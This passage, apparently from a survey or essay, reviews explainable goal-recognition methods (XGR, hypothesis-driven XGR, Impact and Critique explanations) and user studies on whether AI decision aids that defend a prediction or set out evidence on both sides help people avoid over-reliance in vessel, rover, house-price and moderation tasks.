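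Real Coast Guard staff have given their views on explanations, though for a different task. In *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024) worked with watchstanders, the staff on duty at a command center in Boston, to design AI tools for search and rescue. Given a free choice, the watchstanders were most interested in automating data entry. They worried about spending extra time correcting the AI, about its safety in life-or-death situations and about who would be liable if it failed.

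Participants liked being able to check the prototypes' suggested answers against their source. If the tool filled in that a boat had no oars, for instance, it highlighted the words in the emergency call that it had relied on. "You can go directly to the source in the transcript," one participant said. Participants also suggested hiding the live transcript during a call because it could distract or bias them. Haque and colleagues collected these reactions to mock-ups but did not measure whether the features improved decisions.

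XGR's markers similarly link to the source when they identify a point on the vessel's track, but they don't show whether the recognizer accounted for the weather or coverage at that point.

Goal recognition researchers have found domain experts hard to recruit. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues could not find real users for their study of planetary rovers, and are adding think-aloud sessions with a few highly engaged participants. Alshehri and colleagues again used Prolific workers for a later maritime study, and they list having only one type of participant as a limitation. Neither team has yet reported testing its explanations with domain experts.

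## Should an explanation defend the prediction or set out evidence on both sides?

XGR explains a prediction by defending it. When a passenger asks why the recognizer predicted the supermarket and not the gas station, XGR leaves out the evidence for the gas station, so the explanation gives the passenger little help in spotting a wrong prediction.

### Bluster and Prudence

Tim Miller, one of XGR's designers, has proposed an alternative to explanations that defend a prediction. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares most decision aids to Bluster, a friend with good judgment who tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence, another friend with good judgment, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. The program may narrow down the options,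 but the person chooses which ones to examine and makes the judgment.

His main example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which narrows seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color as evidence against it.

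Miller objects to recommendations mainly because they take control away from people and fix their attention on one option, and because they don't fit how people decide. In Gary Klein's studies, experts used intuition to narrow the options to a few and then looked for evidence about each. Someone who receives a recommendation also has to work out whether the machine's reasoning is sound.

One study that Miller cites supports only part of his case. Rudolph (2003) found that trainee anesthesiologists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. That is a good reason to show people counterevidence, but it doesn't show that they are better off without an initial suggestion, although the trainees reached their first conclusions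 themselves rather than having them suggested.

Miller grants much of the case for Bluster. Someone who agrees with a recommendation can check that they agree for similar reasons, and someone who disagrees may learn what they missed. Recommendations also leave people with less information to consider. They may be the best approach for decisions made at scale, such as when an officer has 200 vessels on the screen and can't weigh both sides for each one.

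Miller proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also recommends it for expert fields such as medicine and law. Miller expects evaluative AI to take more effort than a recommendation and to be less popular. He also accepts that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

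### Scoring each goal against all the others

Hypothesis-driven XGR, by Alshehri and colleagues, applies Miller's idea to goal recognition. The original XGR compares the predicted goal with one rival at a time. The new version compares every goal with all the others together:

score(g) = log [odds of g after the observations ÷ odds of g at the start]

The odds of a goal are the probability that it is the true goal divided by the probability that it is not. With three equally likely goals, each starts at odds of 1 to 2, or 0.5. If the supermarket's probability rises to 0.49, its odds are about 0.95. That is 1.9 times the starting odds, and the natural logarithm of 1.9 is 0.64.

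The evidence for a goal is found where its score is highest, and the evidence against it is found where its score drops the most. The table shows the published scores for the car. The car turns right on the third move and passes the gas station turn-off on the last two.

| Goal | Moves 1 and 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
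| Park | 0 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.76 | None | Move 3 |
| Gas station | 0 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.11 | Move 4 | Move 6 |
| Supermarket | 0 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 | Move 6 | None |

The scores contain small errors. Converted back into probabilities, they should add up to one after every move, but they add up to 1.03, 1.01, 1.01 and 0.99 after moves 3 to 6, which is too far off for rounding to explain. These errors change which move counts as the evidence against the gas station. Its published score drops by 0.17 at move 5 and 0.20 at move 6, so the evidence is move 6. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one changes the drops to 0.17 and 0.16, which makes the drop at move 5 slightly larger. The sensible explanation is that the car drove past the turn-off, which took both moves.

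The printed definition of refuting evidence points one step too early. Taken literally, it would identify move 2 as the reason the park became a less likely goal, even though the car was still on the best route to all three goals at that point.

Comparing a goal with all the others at once can also produce evidence that doesn't distinguish it from a particular rival. Move 4 counts as evidence for the gas station only because it took the car farther from the park, and it has the same score, 0.26, for the supermarket. The display would list it in the gas station's favor, but it wouldn't help a passenger tell whether the car was going to the gas station or the supermarket. The original XGR avoids this problem by comparing goals in pairs.

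### A second study of vessels

Alshehri and colleagues tested the new version with 275 people from Prolific. As in their earlier vessel study, participants judged which of three ports a vessel was heading for and whether the Coast Guard should intervene. There were six scenarios, two of them simple because they depended on a single source of information. Each participant used one of three versions:

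- The prediction version (96 people) gave the recognizer's predicted goal and XGR's reasons for it.
- The probability version (89 people) gave the same reasons with a probability for each goal.
- The two-sided version (90 people) gave evidence for and against each goal, with no prediction or probabilities.

The table shows how accurate people were with the two-sided version compared with the other two, as measured by Brier scores. A dash means there was no significant difference.

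| Scenario | Destination: against prediction | Destination: against probabilities | Coast Guard: against prediction | Coast Guard: against probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple) | Worse | – | – | – |
| 2 (simple) | Worse | – | Better | Better |
| 3 (hard) | Worse | – | Worse | – |
| 4 (hard) | Better | – | – | Better |
| 5 (hard) | Better | – | – | – |
| 6 (hard) | Better | Better | Worse | – |

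Alshehri and colleagues conclude that a plain prediction with reasons works better in simple cases and that two-sided evidence works better in complex ones. In the four hard destination scenarios, the two-sided version beat the prediction version three times but the probability version only once. The Coast Guard results show no clear pattern.

The results may have depended on whether the recognizer was right rather than on how difficult the scenario was. The recognizer was right half the time, and the prediction version did better on destinations in half of the scenarios. If the recognizer was right in scenarios 1 to 3 and wrong in 4 to 6, people who saw its prediction could have done well in the first three and badly in the rest by copying it. This is a guess, because the paper's text doesn't list which scenarios the recognizer got right. It would explain why the results for scenario 3,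 which the researchers had designed to be hard, resembled those for the simple scenarios.

In the destination task, people with the two-sided version relied less on the recognizer, which fits this account. They followed its mistakes less often than people with the prediction version (p < 0.001) or the probability version (p = 0.02), but they also made more errors when it was right (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Reliance did not differ significantly on the Coast Guard decision.

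People weren't slower with the two-sided version, although Miller's account would suggest they should be. They took about as long with the prediction version and about 15 percent longer with the probability version. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that people may have used the evidence to confirm what they already thought instead of examining all the options. If so, the two-sided version reduced over-reliance without producing much of the careful comparison that was supposed to be its advantage.

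People also liked the two-sided version slightly less, rating it less satisfying (p = 0.05) and less detailed (p = 0.03) than the version that defended the prediction, though the overall tests across the three groups were not significant. They rated it less predictable than either alternative, and it did not raise trust on any measure. *Explainable Goal Recognition Systems* (Alshehri, 2025), the doctoral thesis that brings this work together, concludes that the two models "enhance trust in GR agents", but this study's results don't support that claim for the two-sided model.

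### Impact and Critique explanations

Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues' program always gives the prediction and the evidence for it, but adds objections when the prediction looks doubtful. Its Impact explanations contain only the supporting evidence, while its Critique explanations also assess whether the actor's other actions fit the prediction.

In their example, three planetary rovers gather rock and soil samples at numbered locations and send back data. Each of the six possible missions requires a different set of samples. After ten actions, the recognizer assigns a probability of 23.7 percent to Mission 2, 22.5 percent to Mission 6, 18.4 percent to Mission 1 and 17.7 percent to Mission 4. The other two are each below 10 percent.

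The program first decides which missions to present as likely. It uses the recent history of the probabilities to estimate a range for the most probable mission, here 22.2 to 24.4 percent for Mission 2. Mission 6's probability falls within that range, so the explanation names both as likely.

It then scores each observation by how much it changed a mission's probability, with a discount for age:

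contribution of observation t = (probability after t − probability before t) × γ^(T − t)

T is the number of observations so far, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, a rise of 10 percentage points at the third of ten observations counts as only 4.8 points. A designer can lower γ to favor recent events or set it to 1 to remove the discount.

Finally, the program groups positive contributions of similar size into clusters and mentions the observations in the top cluster. If the contributions were 10, 9, 2 and 1, it would probably mention the first two. A fixed cutoff could separate the 10 from the 9, even though they are nearly equal. The top cluster usually has five observations or fewer, whereas XGR normally gives one observation.

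In the rover example, the Impact explanation includes only the oldest observation. Rover 1 drove from location 5 to location 2, which raised the probabilities of Missions 2 and 6 by about 10 and 8 percentage points. If all six missions were equally likely at the start, this move took Mission 2 to nearly 27 percent, and the next nine actions together lowered it to 23.7 percent, a decline the explanation leaves out.

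The program uses a separate model of the domain and a planner to find objections. It assumes that each action brings the actor closer to meeting at least one requirement of the goal. For each action, it identifies which requirement the action met or made easier to meet, and records the links in a dependency graph. The table summarizes the graph for this example.

| Actions | Requirement met or made cheaper | Missions with that requirement |
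|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Rock data from location 2 (met) | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4, 6 | Soil data from location 5 (cheaper) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5, 7, 8 | Soil data from location 2 (met) | All six |
| 9, 10 | Soil data from location 3 or 7 (cheaper) | 1 for location 3; 3, 4 and 5 for location 7 |

Only Missions 1 and 4 account for all ten actions. The Critique explanation therefore states that they do, and that Rover 0's last move, from location 2 to location 3, serves no requirement of Missions 2 or 6. When the predicted missions do account for every action, the critique is a single sentence confirming it.

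These objections come from the dependency graph, whereas hypothesis-driven XGR draws the evidence on both sides from the recognizer's own probabilities. The graph can mislead, because a wasted or exploratory move will look like an objection to the true goal. It is also unclear why the recognizer should rank Missions 2 and 6 first if the program can identify other missions that fit better. A designer could use the graph to correct the prediction as well as to criticize it.

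### The rover study

Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues tested the explanations with 141 crowdworkers. Each participant worked through three scenarios, in which the recognizer's top two missions were both right, one right and one wrong, or both wrong. Participants rated the likelihood of each mission from one to seven before seeing the prediction, after seeing it, and after reading an explanation. Forty-seven participants read only Impact explanations, 46 read only Critique explanations, and 48 read an Impact explanation followed by a Critique.

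The table gives the average ratings of the correct missions just before and after the explanation, for the two groups that saw only one type. Higher ratings are better.

| Prediction | Impact: before → after | Critique: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.23 → 5.64 | 5.09 → 5.56 |
| Partly right | 4.66 → 4.71 | 4.60 → 4.98 |
| Wrong | 4.48 → 4.36 | 4.23 → 4.23 |

Ratings rose significantly with Critique explanations when the prediction was right (p = 0.02), and there was a trend towards a rise when it was partly right (p = 0.095). In the group that saw both types of explanation, ratings rose significantly in both cases. The critique made no significant difference when the prediction was wrong, although this was when people needed it most. It also didn't reduce ratings of incorrect missions in any scenario.

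None of the changes with Impact explanations was significant, but this doesn't show that Critique explanations are better. When the prediction was right, the average rating rose by 0.41 with Impact and 0.47 with Critique, and the study found no significant difference between the two types. The critique added only one sentence when the prediction was right. The study also had no group that rated again without reading an explanation, so some of the rise may have come from looking at the problem again.

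Participants who saw both types nevertheless preferred the Critique on five of the six qualities they rated. Their preference was clearest when the prediction was partly or wholly wrong. With wrong predictions, they rated the Critique 5.5 out of 7 for completeness, compared with 3.6 for the Impact explanation. They also thought the Critique better helped them judge when to trust the AI (5.2 against 4.5), but it had not led them to trust the wrong predictions any less.

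### Hiding the prediction or arguing with it

Two-sided evidence made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction in the vessel study but not in the rover study. One likely reason is that the vessel participants never saw the prediction, while the rover participants had seen it and rated the missions again before any objections appeared.

Research outside goal recognition supports this. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of evaluative AI with 302 lay people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, with help from a model that was wrong about half of them. The evidence consisted of weights for features such as the house's age. For the two groups that saw no prediction, over-reliance means choosing the same wrong price as the model.

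| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Only the evidence about the predicted price | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points, whether people then saw evidence about one price or all three. With the prediction hidden, evidence about all three prices also kept people from missing the right answer. Critiques may have failed in the rover study because the prediction stayed on the screen.

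*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 290 people's answers to word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers measured how well people told real themes from false ones and, separately, how much evidence they needed to accept a theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence than people with no AI, even when they had tools for exploring alternatives. The amount they needed was lower by 0.19 without the tools and 0.21 with them, on the study's scale.

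Without a recommendation, the drop was 0.09, which was not significant but was still about half of the drop with a plain recommendation, so evidence alone may also have had some effect. A Coast Guard officer with a lower threshold would catch more illegal boats but also stop more innocent ones, and overall accuracy might not reveal the change.

Hiding the prediction does not always prevent mistakes, because the evidence can be just as misleading. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, the evidence strongly favored a medium price and every participant chose it, but the true price was high.

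People may also skip the evidence. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had people estimate from 20 characteristics how likely someone was to earn more than the median income. In the evaluative version, they had to press buttons to see evidence for and against. This version did not significantly improve their estimates, and they used the evidence only superficially. Miller's proposal centers on letting people control what they examine, but this also lets them examine very little. By contrast, *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, built the documents into the task's interface. About two-thirds of participants opened every document, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim.

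Goal recognition also provides an exception. In the first vessel study, adding counterfactual actions to XGR's markers reduced over-reliance even though the probabilities stayed on the screen. This may be because a turn on a map is easier to check than a statement that an action contributes to none of a mission's requirements.

### How often the recognizer is right

Whether people benefit from being more independent of advice depends on how good the advice is. The clearest figures come from *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal social media posts and chose the law that each post broke. One group saw one suggested law with a rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI.

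When the AI was wrong, 74 percent of people given arguments for both sides chose the right law, compared with 46 percent of those given a suggestion. This happened even though the wrong law still had the stronger arguments. When the AI was right, the figures were 82 and 87 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions on these cases took a median of 236 seconds with arguments for both sides and 204 seconds with a suggestion.

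If both differences are real, people working with an AI that is right half the time, as in this experiment, would choose correctly in 78 percent of cases with two-sided arguments and 66 percent with a suggestion. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, they would choose correctly in 82 percent of cases with two-sided arguments and 85 percent with a suggestion. People would be equally accurate with either design if the AI were right about 86 percent of the time.

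The vessel and house-price studies also used models that were wrong half the time, which favors any design that makes people follow the model less. Goal recognizers vary widely in accuracy, and results from a model that fails half the time are weak evidence about one that rarely fails, unless the rare failures matter much more than the other cases.

Two-sided arguments also didn't improve people's written justifications in Sekwenz and colleagues' study, where independent coders found no reliable difference between the three groups. An officer who has to justify boarding a vessel might therefore make a better choice with two-sided arguments but still write a poor report.

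### What people prefer

In both goal recognition studies, participants' preferences would mislead a designer. Participants in the vessel study were somewhat less satisfied with the version that protected them from wrong predictions, and those in the rover study preferred critiques that did not protect them. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But participants who used the two kinds of help in the vessel study gave better ratings to the version that resembled Bluster.

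Participants' ratings depend on more than how useful an explanation is. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues mention research in which people generally preferred longer explanations, and their critiques were much longer than Impact explanations when the prediction was flawed. Most of the differences in ratings also disappeared when each participant saw only one type, because either one seemed adequate on its own. A prediction with reasons appeals for the opposite reason, since it offers a complete story and saves effort. In *Show me the evidence*, people liked explanations in plain language, but they judged the AI's output successfully with any type of explanation as long as they could see the evidence.

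### Evidence that experts could dispute

Evaluative AI is meant for expert decisions, and its psychological basis comes largely from studies of experts. But the participants in both goal recognition studies were crowdworkers, who had little knowledge they could use to challenge a wrong prediction. Experts may instead rely too little on the AI. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists made too little use of accurate advice when they formed their own opinion first. A design that increases under-reliance could do such experts more harm than good.

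Few studies directly compare explanations that defend a prediction with those that set out evidence on both sides. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. When they saw only the AI's label, tutors accepted 66 percent of its mistakes and crowdworkers accepted 76 percent. When the AI gave only written reasoning as its explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that a fluent argument can reduce the protection that experience gives against AI mistakes.

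Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the change in threshold, because participants who knew more about the task were better at recognizing themes but had similar thresholds. However, these participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and Benk and Miller list expert populations as a subject for future work.

Experts might also need to add what they know to the evidence, but hypothesis-driven XGR has no way to take in an officer's knowledge that, for example, a storm had knocked out signals in the area. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, argue for replacing weight of evidence with a network of arguments that could include such knowledge. Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis has a starting weight, and links show which ones support or attack others. A formula then calculates the strength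 of each hypothesis and ranks them. Evidence can attack other evidence, so the officer could add the storm as an argument against the lost signal and see whether "hiding" fell below "fishing legally". The proposal is a position paper with no user study, and someone would have to supply the weights. It would also bring back a ranking, which could draw people's attention to the top goal much as a prediction does.
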